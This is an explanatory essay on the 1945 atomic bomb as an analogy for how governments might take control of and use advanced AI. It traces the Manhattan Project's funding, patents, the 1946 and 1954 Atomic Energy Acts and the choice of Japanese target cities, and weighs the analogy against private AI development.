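# The atomic bomb in 1945 as a comparison for how governments may control and use advanced AI

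## The comparison and what it claims

People often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to the atomic bombs of 1945, especially when asking how governments will gain control of it and use it. The United States government paid for the bomb, built it in secret, owned it, and used it on two Japanese cities less than seven years after the laboratory discovery that made it possible. Many people expect AI to move from laboratories to state control in the same way, while others think the bomb was an exception.

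### From fission to the Soviet test

The dates below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, except that of the 1941 funding decision, which comes from the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology*.

- December 1938: the German radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus.
- 2 August 1939: Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, writes to President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium research might lead to powerful bombs and that German physicists are working on it.
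- September to October 1941: Roosevelt commits funds, after American scientists and their British colleagues have pressed for a large bomb project.
- 19 January 1942: six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, he approves production of the bomb.
- 13 August 1942: the Army Corps of Engineers sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gives the Manhattan Project its name.
- 2 December 1942: Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
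- 7 May 1945: Germany surrenders.
- 16 July 1945: the project tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: the United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan surrenders five days after the second attack.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which frees more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012) explains that the builders need enough fissile material to keep the reaction going (a critical mass), and must bring it together so fast that the reaction spreads before the bomb blows itself apart. Getting the material is the hard part. Uranium-235 can be used, but it makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it is slow and very expensive because it is chemically identical to the rest and almost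 as heavy. Plutonium can also be used, but it must be made in a reactor.

The device in the New Mexico test held about 13½ pounds (6 kilograms) of plutonium and exploded with the force of some 21,000 tons of TNT. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had spent $2.2 billion, and at its peak it employed 130,000 people. Design mattered less than material, at least for the uranium bomb, whose makers trusted the mechanism enough to send it to Hiroshima without a full test. Nobody else had the material, which came from a few enormous plants in Tennessee and Washington State that a government could build, guard and keep secret.

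### Frontier AI models and who pays for them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. The political scientist Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, adds to the definition that such a model could have abilities that put public safety at severe risk. A developer trains the model by running vast quantities of text and other data through specialised chips. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The bomb offers no real parallel to this, because a spy who stole the drawings still needed plutonium to build one.

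Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make these models and sell access to them. The comparison with the bomb is usually about what these companies may make next, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

Private investors have paid for most of AI's development. The economic historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, considers this the main difference from the 1940s and describes an industry funded by great personal fortunes, junk bonds and financial engineering. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have set off a stock market crash. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an essay on the head of OpenAI and the physicist who led the bomb laboratory, also calls the two projects polar opposites, because the US government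 started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. This contrast is slightly overstated, because AI also developed with the support of publicly funded research, electricity infrastructure and tax incentives, as Kim points out in *Why we need a TVA for AI*.

Those who pay for the technology also make the decisions about it. An American president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) observes that the heads of a few companies decide whether to release a new AI model.

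### Four claims in one

People who say that AI will go the way of the bomb usually assert four things at once:

1. Governments take over technologies that they regard as decisive.
2. A government that has such a technology uses it.
3. The use decides the conflict.
4. Control afterwards stays with the state.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. The hydrogen bomb is an example of takeover without use. President Harry Truman ordered faster work on it in January 1950, and the United States built it, but no country has ever used one in war. Use may also not be decisive. Fehner and Gosling write only that the two atomic bombs helped to end the war in the Pacific, and historians have long disputed how much they helped. An army could also win a war with a technology that private firms continued to own and sell, in which case its use would be decisive without a takeover.

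A government can keep control of a technology even when that technology did not decide a war. During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to secure a key ingredient of explosives. Nobody credits them with winning the war. Henry Ford bid for them in 1921, but Congress eventually turned him down. Kim recounts that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public body, later widened public control over the region's electric power.

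The claim about lasting control can also mean either that the US government kept the bomb from private companies or that it kept the bomb from other countries, and the two are easily confused. The government did keep its domestic monopoly on atomic energy after the war, through a 1946 law that transferred the Army's plants and laboratories to a civilian commission. But the United States was the only country with the bomb for just four years, until the Soviet Union built its own.

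The only real link between the claims is that governments take over a technology because of what they expect it to do. Roosevelt approved the bomb before anyone had produced a chain reaction, and the Army then put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes. So the case for expecting a government takeover of AI would be only slightly weaker if historians showed that the bombs had hardly affected Japan's decision to surrender. Officials who expect AI to be decisive may act on that expectation, and they may be mistaken.

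Someone can think each step of the comparison is likely and still have reason to think a full repetition of 1945 is unlikely. If they give a government takeover of advanced AI a 70 per cent chance, the government's use of it after a takeover 70 per cent, and each of the two remaining steps 70 per cent if the earlier steps happen, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

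### How common the comparison is

Analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and, by Gibbons's count, at least fifty other things. She judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the others and is now "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The White House has also tied its Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, to the Manhattan Project, as Tooze notes in a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026).

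People draw the comparison for very different purposes. Wright uses it to call for winning a race. Hundreds of leading figures in AI used it as a warning when they signed a one-sentence statement that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* reproduces and criticises that statement. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction to argue that private owners should not have it. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, looks to the bomb's makers to ask why people build a thing that they believe could destroy civilisation. Gibbons and Tooze bring the comparison up because they think it misleads. Because the comparison supports racing, abolition and nationalisation equally well, it cannot settle much between them.

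Scholars have made the comparison often enough for Hatz to review the literature. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that pairs artificial intelligence with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", and followed up the reference lists of what she found. She looked for works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She was left with 43 after excluding those that discussed the analogy without really studying a nuclear case or theory, those that made no recommendations, and those that proposed extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI.

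She sorts them into four problem areas:

- Early development and control. These studies look at the years when scientists knew that a bomb was possible and nobody had one. Katja Grace examined Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and found limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would buy AI developers little extra time for safety work.
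- International security. Here researchers borrow from the theory of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turn mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", where each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it would need. Others look for a chokepoint and settle on advanced chips, which would play the part of fissile material.
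- International institutions and agreements. The favourite model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most of the studies that discuss it also stress its limits, since software is far harder to monitor than uranium.
- Domestic safety regulation. From nuclear power comes the rule that an operator must show in advance that its risks stay below a fixed threshold, and from nuclear law come schemes for deciding who pays after a disaster.

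Almost all these writers know that AI differs from the bomb in being a general-purpose technology, consisting of software and being led by private industry, and that no disaster like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can still be useful, because much of its use does not depend on close similarity. It supplies a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, as well as warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American scheme of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and one of the reviewed studies concludes from this that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. The analogy also makes radical proposals respectable, since serious people once made proposals just as radical. Researchers can also learn from a poor fit by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

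This is a persuasive defence of looking to the 1940s for ideas, but it gives much less support to a prediction. The argument that governments will take over AI because they took over the bomb works only if the causes are alike, so AI's private ownership, civilian usefulness and ease of copying are objections to it. Hatz selected the 43 works because they draw lessons from nuclear history. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe acknowledge in one of them that this history is a single case, so the works are not 43 separate pieces of evidence.

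### From customer to owner

The best-known official version of the comparison shows how loosely people use it. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners had approved. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners set a high bar for AGI, defining it as systems that equal or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

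The recommendation was milder than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give items that AI depends on a "DX rating", the top grade in a system that makes suppliers fill certain government orders before all others. No company or data centre would be transferred to the state. The political mood was also very different from that of 1942. Axios (2025) reported a few months later that both parties were eager to outcompete China and that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the AI industry much.

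"Government control" can thus mean anything from placing a large order to outright ownership. The table lists the main degrees of centralisation, which means bringing the decisions to develop and use a technology into one body.

| The government's position | What it decides | What stays with the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether to buy | Everything else |
| Favoured customer | What it funds for years ahead, and whose orders come first | Design, release, other customers |
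| Holder of a veto | Whether a dangerous product may go out | What to build |
| Controller without ownership ("soft nationalisation") | Much of what firms build, protect and release, through contracts, regulation, security rules or legal threats | Ownership and profit |
| Leader of the project | When development starts and stops; it also acquires the result | The work itself, under contract |
| Owner (nationalisation) | Everything | Nothing |

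The Commission's proposal has the name of a government-led project and, for the most part, the tools of a favoured customer.

More ownership does not always bring more control. Kim mentions two current ideas that would separate the two. Golden shares would give a government a veto when public safety is at stake, with hardly any ownership, while publicly held nonvoting shares would give citizens part of the profits but no say. The builder and the owner can also be different. During the war a private company, War Emergency Pipelines, built the two major oil pipelines from Texas to the East, and the federal government owned them. Opponents of state control recognize that ownership is only part of the issue. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against central management of AI as well as government ownership.

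The Manhattan Project belongs at the bottom of the table, under government ownership, but the government came to own it in a different way from the one Ackerman recommends for AI. The federal government built the plants in Tennessee and Washington State with public money, and there was no private bomb industry to seize. A government that wanted to own frontier AI today would have to take it from existing companies and their shareholders.

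## How the US government took control of atomic energy, 1939 to 1954

At the start of 1939 the US government had no part in research on nuclear fission. Eight years later it owned the plants, the fissile material and most of the patents, and the law let it keep the science secret. It gained this control through several handovers, most of them small. Gosling (2010), the Energy Department's chief historian, concludes in *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb* that no single decision created the bomb project, because each decision followed from commitments officials had already made.

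The table, which draws mainly on his account, lists who held the decisions before and after each handover.

| Date | What changed hands | Who decided before | Who decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Federal support for uranium research | The Army and Navy, which had given none | The Uranium Committee, advising the president |
| June 1940 | Research funds and publication | The Uranium Committee; physicists and their journals | The National Defense Research Committee, under Vannevar Bush |
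| October to December 1941 | Overall policy, including whether to build a bomb | Bush and his committees | Roosevelt, with a small Top Policy Group |
| June to September 1942 | Sites, construction, materials and most of the budget | Bush's research office | The Army, with Leslie Groves in charge from September |
| January 1947 | The whole atomic programme | The Army | A civilian Atomic Energy Commission |

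### From university laboratories to the Army

Leo Szilard tried to control the technology before any government did. In 1934 he filed a British patent on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, although he did not know which material could sustain one. British officials doubted the patent's importance, but it stayed secret until 1949, as the historian Wellerstein notes in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*. After the discovery of fission, Szilard urged other physicists to keep their results to themselves, but he could not compel them. Katja Grace, whose study of his campaign Hatz reviews, concludes that he made physicists more aware of where their work could lead and probably helped later censorship along.

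Scientists first asked the Army and Navy for money and got none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of Roosevelt, bypassed the armed forces and took the Einstein letter directly to the president on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the funds, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein Letter*, Roosevelt agreed because he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with atomic bombs.

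Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee of civilians and officers under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. In February 1940 it obtained the first federal money, $6,000, for an experiment by Szilard and Enrico Fermi. The committee controlled very little. Scientists did most of the work in 1939 and 1940 in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it.

Bush, a science administrator in Washington, wanted the government to organise research for a war he thought the United States would have to join. In June 1940, with France about to fall, Roosevelt approved his proposal for a National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes. The new committee had its own funds and took over the Uranium Committee. Bush removed the military officers from the Uranium Committee and kept foreign-born scientists off it, which excluded Szilard and Fermi. He also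 stopped the publication of articles on uranium, which Szilard had only been able to ask his colleagues to withhold.

Bush gained more authority in June 1941, when Roosevelt made him head of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development, which reported directly to the president. He still had no good reason to build a bomb. Two National Academy of Sciences reviews that spring and summer disappointed him because the reviewers expected no bomb before 1945 and promised no immediate uses.

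A British report changed his mind. In July 1941 he received a draft from the MAUD Committee, scientists whom the British government had asked to study whether a bomb was possible. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to move as fast as possible with research and to ask the Army about construction, but not to start production without further permission. From then on the decision to build a bomb belonged to the White House. Roosevelt took advice from a Top Policy Group of five: Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, War Secretary Henry Stimson and Army Chief of Staff George Marshall. An American review confirmed the main British conclusions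 in November and put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. Roosevelt approved the review and returned it to Bush in January 1942, advising him to keep it "in your own safe".

Bush needed the Army to build factories. In May 1942 his scientists could not tell which of four methods of making fissile material would work best, so they recommended preparing all four for production. Roosevelt approved transferring part of the project to the Army on 17 June, according to the encyclopedia article *S 1 Executive Committee*. The Army would get $54 million of the budget proposed for 1943, and Bush's office, which kept the university research and pilot plants, would get about $30 million.

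The first officer in charge was cautious and put off buying an excellent site in Tennessee. On 17 September the Army gave the project to Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he moved to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. Scientists kept one of the three seats on the Military Policy Committee, and the Army and the Navy held the other two. That committee chose the production methods in November, and the scientists' own committee approved the choice two days later. The physicists in Chicago, who were about to produce the first chain reaction, were disappointed to learn that a private company would build and run the production plants. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale construction.

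### Contracts and patents

Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to make the plutonium, but its managers resisted. They thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely, and nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction would work. Groves told them that the president wanted the work done and that it could affect the outcome of the war. "It became a question of patriotic duty to do it, so we did", the DuPont manager Crawford Greenewalt recalled, in an account by the Nuclear Museum.

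DuPont worked under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, in which the government repays every cost and adds a fee agreed in advance. The company asked for a fee of one dollar because its leaders feared new accusations of profiteering, after critics had called it a "merchant of death" following the First World War, according to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. The government took all patent rights from the work and agreed to cover the company's liabilities. Roosevelt initialled a letter about the government's responsibility for the unusual hazards, according to Groves's account, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*.

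DuPont therefore took almost no financial risk and gained no stake in the result. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that it later accepted the same one-dollar terms for a hydrogen bomb plant. By then General Electric was running the wartime plutonium plant. Private firms did much of the American nuclear programme's work in government-owned plants.

Patents gave the government a legal claim to the inventions as well. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt ordered officials to control as much of the project as possible through patents. The project's internal history, Manhattan District (1946), describes the patent clauses they used in research contracts. Under the usual "long-form" clause, a contractor could keep its inventions and give the government a licence to use them. Under a "short-form" clause, a government contracting officer decided who would own them. Officials renegotiated the older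 atomic contracts into the short form and made the change retroactive. Established companies could often keep the right to use an invention outside atomic energy. By the end of 1946 the patent division was handling 2,424 contracts and had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications.

Patents normally make inventions public, but the bomb project could file them in secret because a law from the First World War allowed the patent commissioner to keep applications secret in an emergency. Wellerstein found one application, on a chemical detail of uranium enrichment, that the project filed in September 1945 and the Patent Office did not grant until 2004. In his longer article, *Patenting the bomb*, he calls the system an ad hoc attempt at legal control.

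According to WVIA (2008), officials worried that an inventor abroad might patent something first, and that scientists on the project might use their patents to influence how the government used their work. Szilard tried to use his rights to the first reactors this way. Groves told him to sign them over or leave the project, and he signed.

Other claims took much longer to settle. French physicists had applied for reactor patents before the Americans, and in 1959 US courts were still considering whether those patents were valid, according to Nuclear Secrecy. Fermi argued with the government over royalties for a process he had patented in the 1930s (Turchetti 2006, *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*). Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had done most of its basic work on plutonium before it had a contract with Bush's office, so the inventors, the University of California and Bush all wanted the rights.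 That dispute lasted about ten years, until the Atomic Energy Commission paid each inventor $100,000.

### Ore, secrecy and money

Getting enough uranium ore was easier. In 1942 the planners expected to need 150 tons by mid-1944, and 1,200 tons of high-grade ore was already in storage on Staten Island, New York. Eger Murphree, an engineer from Standard Oil who managed supply for Bush, arranged to get more from Canada and from the Colorado Plateau, the only American source.

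Groves also compartmentalised the project, so that people knew only what their own job required. Even the patent lawyers saw only the inventions in their own field, and the most sensitive cases went to a handful of people. Many workers found out what they had been making when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima. Gosling thinks secrecy gave Groves an overwhelming advantage by letting him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

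Congress had little chance to object to the spending. When members asked about the project, Stimson discouraged them from inquiring further or visiting its sites. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Sources differ on how much those leaders knew. The Research Service, which relies partly on Groves, reports that they remained completely in the dark. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* says officials let a small group of politicians in on the secret so that they would approve the money and keep their colleagues quiet.

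This made it easier for costs to grow. An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, Bush later guessed $400 million, and the final cost was about $2.2 billion. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak, nearly one in every thousand Americans.

The Research Service calculates that the project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year. A figure of 0.3 per cent also circulates. Rounding could explain the difference. US GDP in 1945 was about $228 billion, so a year's spending of just under $800 million rounds to 0.3 per cent, and just over rounds to 0.4 per cent. The percentage also depends on the years chosen. By the GDP figures in Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost*, $2.2 billion is about 0.3 per cent of output if spread over 1943 to 1945, and about 0.2 per cent if spread over 1942 to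 1946. Such averages are not comparable with another project's cost in its peak year.

### Soldiers or civilians

The government had built all this under wartime powers and needed a law to keep it. In July 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima, a committee advising Stimson drafted a bill for a permanent nine-member commission with a strong military presence. It reached Congress in October as the May-Johnson bill. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power.

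Many project scientists in Chicago and Tennessee opposed the bill. They had accepted military control of research during the war but wanted to exchange ideas freely again. They particularly disliked the proposed penalties for security breaches, of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Others, including Fermi, thought the bill acceptable. The opponents organised in Washington, the bill stalled in the Senate, and President Truman withdrew his support.

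In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners. Groves objected that its security rules were too weak, that the military's role was too small and that civilians would have custody of the weapons. The House nevertheless passed it by 265 votes to 79, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

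Congress spent ten months arguing about which part of the government should run atomic energy. The government's monopoly was never likely to end, because both bills under debate preserved it.

The law had three main parts:

- Ownership. The U.S. Congress provided for government control of the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". The new Atomic Energy Commission, with five members, took over the wartime monopoly.
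- Patents. Nobody could obtain a new patent on an invention useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons. Congress also revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation, in the section that *Public Law No. 585* (1946) reproduces.
- Information. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the design and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information was secret unless the commission decided to release it. A history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists identifies the Act as the first US statute to set up a programme for restricting information.

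When Congress took control of atomic energy, it acknowledged in the opening lines of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that nobody could yet determine how civilian use would affect society, the economy or politics.

The secrecy rules also shut out Britain and Canada, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Congress relaxed the rules slightly in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed the government to share some data with other countries under restrictions. It kept the ban on possessing or transferring fissile material without the commission's permission.

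### Custody and the president's authority

The Act left the finished bombs with the civilian commission and allowed the president to order their delivery to the armed forces. The military wanted to hold them permanently, since it would have to use them at short notice. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer them. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, argued against it, and Truman left the bombs with the commission.

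The commission won that dispute but lost custody of the weapons within a decade or so. Starting under Dwight Eisenhower, the military gained custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an online commentary on the law from The President and the Bomb. Officers still needed the president's authority to use the weapons.

This authority grew out of practice, because the 1946 Act had no rule about who could order an attack. Truman had already held back a third atomic bombing in August 1945 while he considered Japan's offer to surrender. In September 1948 his National Security Council adopted a policy that left the president to decide whether to use atomic weapons in a war. Civilian control in 1946 had meant a commission that answered to both Congress and the president, but for the use of the weapons it came to mean control by the president alone,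 who could delegate the authority.

### The opening of 1954

In August 1954, Congress rewrote the law to let private companies build and own nuclear reactors. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (Public Law 703) required companies to obtain construction permits and licences. It kept reactor fuel in government ownership, along with all other "special nuclear material", the new legal name for fissile material. Congress ended that ownership rule in 1964.

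The government also released more information. It reviewed its secret patent applications for anything that might be useful in peacetime, and in 1955 the Patent Office granted Fermi and Szilard's reactor patent, more than ten years after the application. The government could let companies run reactors partly because they still needed its permission and fuel.

### What made the takeover possible

The takeover began because of war and the fear of a German bomb. The United States was not yet at war when Roosevelt gave his first approval in 1939 and his go-ahead for intensive research in October 1941, but he had Germany in mind both times. Pearl Harbor then removed the limits on money. The fear was exaggerated, since the German programme had faltered by the middle of 1942 and never got beyond the laboratory. But the Allies did not learn this until late in the war, so the fear affected their decisions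 as much as a justified one would have.

The government could probably have found the money without a war. The Apollo moon programme also reached 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year, and 2.2 per cent of federal spending, more than twice the bomb's share. But Congress decided to fund Apollo, and the public knew what it was for. The war mattered more for secrecy, because it let officials spend $2 billion without explaining the purpose to most of the members of Congress who voted for the money.

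The government's original reasons for control, the war and the threat from Germany, were gone by the autumn of 1945, almost a year before Congress made the monopoly permanent. The emerging rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the government a new reason to keep control, and two features of the technology made this easy.

One was that no market existed yet, so the government had no shareholders to buy out and no customers to cut off. DuPont did not even want to stay in the business. The only private property was a small number of patents, yet disputes over them lasted a decade or more.

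The technology also depended on a material that a government could own. Fissile material came from rare ore and huge plants, so a ban on private possession was practical. Knowledge was harder to control. Bush and Conant told Stimson in September 1944 that a free country could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, and the Soviet test of 1949 proved them right. But the government kept its monopoly within the United States after that test, because an American company that knew how to build a bomb still had no legal way to get the uranium or plutonium.

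## How the decision to use the bomb was made

No document shows President Truman choosing between an invasion of Japan and the atomic bomb, although popular accounts of August 1945 say he did. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) finds no evidence that any senior American official considered whether to use the bomb, although they discussed at length how, where and when to use it. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025), a book on Truman and the bomb, also disputes the popular accounts.

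The dispute over whether officials considered not using the bomb bears on the claim that a government with a decisive weapon will use it. If they did consider it, another government could weigh the use of a similar weapon and refuse. Otherwise, having the bomb led almost automatically to using it. Historians have to work out what happened from minutes, diaries and memoranda. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects many of these and summarises the arguments over them.

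### Truman's briefing in April

Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Roosevelt died, and did not grasp the full scale of the bomb project until Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April. Groves brought a 23-page report, and he recalled years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained about having to read papers. The meeting lasted at most 45 minutes, and Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

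In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that the bomb should help to win the war sooner and save American lives. He expected each bomb to have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He also wrote that a uranium bomb would be ready around 1 August and that Japan had always been the expected target. Stimson's own three-page paper dealt mostly with the years after the war. He warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely and that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation if nobody controlled it. As far as the surviving papers show, neither man asked the new president whether he wanted to use the bomb.

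### Choosing the cities

For months, the project's technical staff had been planning to hit a city. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw Groves, had recommended a military target. By December 1944 William Parsons, who ran the ordnance division at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, was asking only which Japanese city to destroy. He and his colleagues thought of the bomb as a blast weapon, and blast does the most damage where there are many lightly built houses.

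Groves set up a Target Committee of Air Force officers and project scientists, which first met on 27 April. It met again on 10 and 11 May in the office of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. According to its summary, the Target Committee (1945) wanted important targets in urban areas more than three miles across, which blast could damage effectively and which other bombers were unlikely to attack before August. It graded five places:

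| Target | Grade | What the committee noted |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | A million people; an intellectual centre, whose inhabitants could better appreciate the weapon |
| Hiroshima | AA | An army depot and port in the middle of a city; nearby hills might focus the blast |
| Yokohama | A | Aircraft factories, docks and refineries, but the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Japan |
| Kokura | A | One of Japan's largest arsenals, with city buildings around it |
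| Niigata | B | A port with machine-tool works and oil refineries |

The members wanted the first bomb to have the greatest psychological effect on Japan and to be spectacular enough for the world to recognise its importance. They decided against any small, isolated military target because a slight miss would waste the bomb. They also discussed sending fire bombers the next day, when the city's fire brigades would probably be unable to respond.

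Undamaged Japanese cities were becoming scarce. The Army Air Forces had been burning cities since March, and by late April the planners choosing targets for the atomic bomb regarded Tokyo as "practically rubble". The notes of their first meeting, quoted on Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy, gave the bombers' aim as "not leaving one stone lying on the other". The Twentieth Air Force planned to eliminate every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946, according to Fehner and Gosling. The atomic planners therefore had to ask it to spare some. A directive of 15 May reserved Hiroshima, Kyoto and Niigata for the atomic bomb. Yokohama was not on the list, and bombers burned it two weeks later.

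Stimson thought he had been promised that American aircraft would carry out only precision bombing in Japan. After reading press reports of a raid on Tokyo, he questioned General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, on 1 June. Arnold told him that Japanese industry was scattered among workers' homes, so bombers could hardly destroy it without harming civilians. Stimson gave only one firm instruction in reply, which was not to bomb Kyoto.

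Three months before the fire raids began, Parsons had already assumed that the atomic target would be a city, so the raids did not cause that choice. Malloy thinks they did make it easier for Stimson and others to accept.

### Stimson, Kyoto and the Interim Committee

On 28 May the Target Committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata as targets. It recommended dropping the first bomb in the centre of the chosen city and ignoring the factories, which were small and mostly on the outskirts.

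Stimson and Marshall had not seen this advice when they discussed the bomb the next day. Marshall suggested using it first on a purely military target, such as a large naval installation. If that did not work, he thought the United States should name several manufacturing areas and warn the inhabitants to leave before destroying those areas.

On 30 May Stimson demanded the target list from Groves, who tried to delay by saying that Marshall should see it first. As Groves remembered it, Stimson replied that he was "the kingpin" on this matter. He rejected Kyoto. Groves wrote in a note that day that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto", so they may have objected to the whole approach as well as to Kyoto.

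If so, the objection lasted a day. On 31 May Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which he had set up earlier that month with Truman's approval. The Nuclear Museum lists its official tasks as wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and legislation. Nobody had formally asked it whether to use the bomb. Its members spent most of the morning on postwar questions, and Marshall left at lunchtime. In the afternoon they agreed with Conant's suggestion that the best target was a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". They also agreed to give no warning. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible.

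Malloy argues that Stimson agreed partly because he deceived himself, and that Groves encouraged this. A war plant sounded like a military target. Groves knew that his own planners had decided to ignore the factories, but he did not correct Stimson or Conant. The air crews on Tinian, the island base for the attacks, later picked aiming points that would do the most damage to the city as a whole.

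Stimson took the recommendations to Truman on 6 June. He also complained about the fire raids, for two reasons that were hard to reconcile. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and he feared that the Air Force would leave no intact city on which the new weapon could "show its strength". Stimson wrote in his diary that Truman "laughed and said he understood". Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945) records that the committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June, this time calling for a "dual target" of a military installation or war plant next to homes.

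Groves kept trying to get Kyoto back on the target list. Stimson discussed the city with Truman for the last time on 24 July at Potsdam, near Berlin, where the Allied leaders were meeting. He argued that bombing Kyoto would be a wanton act that could leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. Kyoto stayed off the list, and the planners added Nagasaki.

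### The alternatives

Ernest Lawrence, a physicist advising the Interim Committee, suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. According to OSTI, the others feared that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would lose the shock of a surprise attack. Oppenheimer and Groves said that only an attack on real buildings would show what the bomb could do. The United States would have only two bombs in early August, so a demonstration would have used half of them, though OSTI does not list this as a reason.

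Marshall's idea of warning the inhabitants of a target area had gone no further than Stimson's office. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, later said that at a White House meeting on 18 June he had proposed telling Japan about the bomb if an offer to let it keep the emperor failed. The minutes refer only to "certain other matters", and accounts of what he said rest on later recollections. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the Allies threatened Japan with "prompt and utter destruction" without mentioning the bomb.

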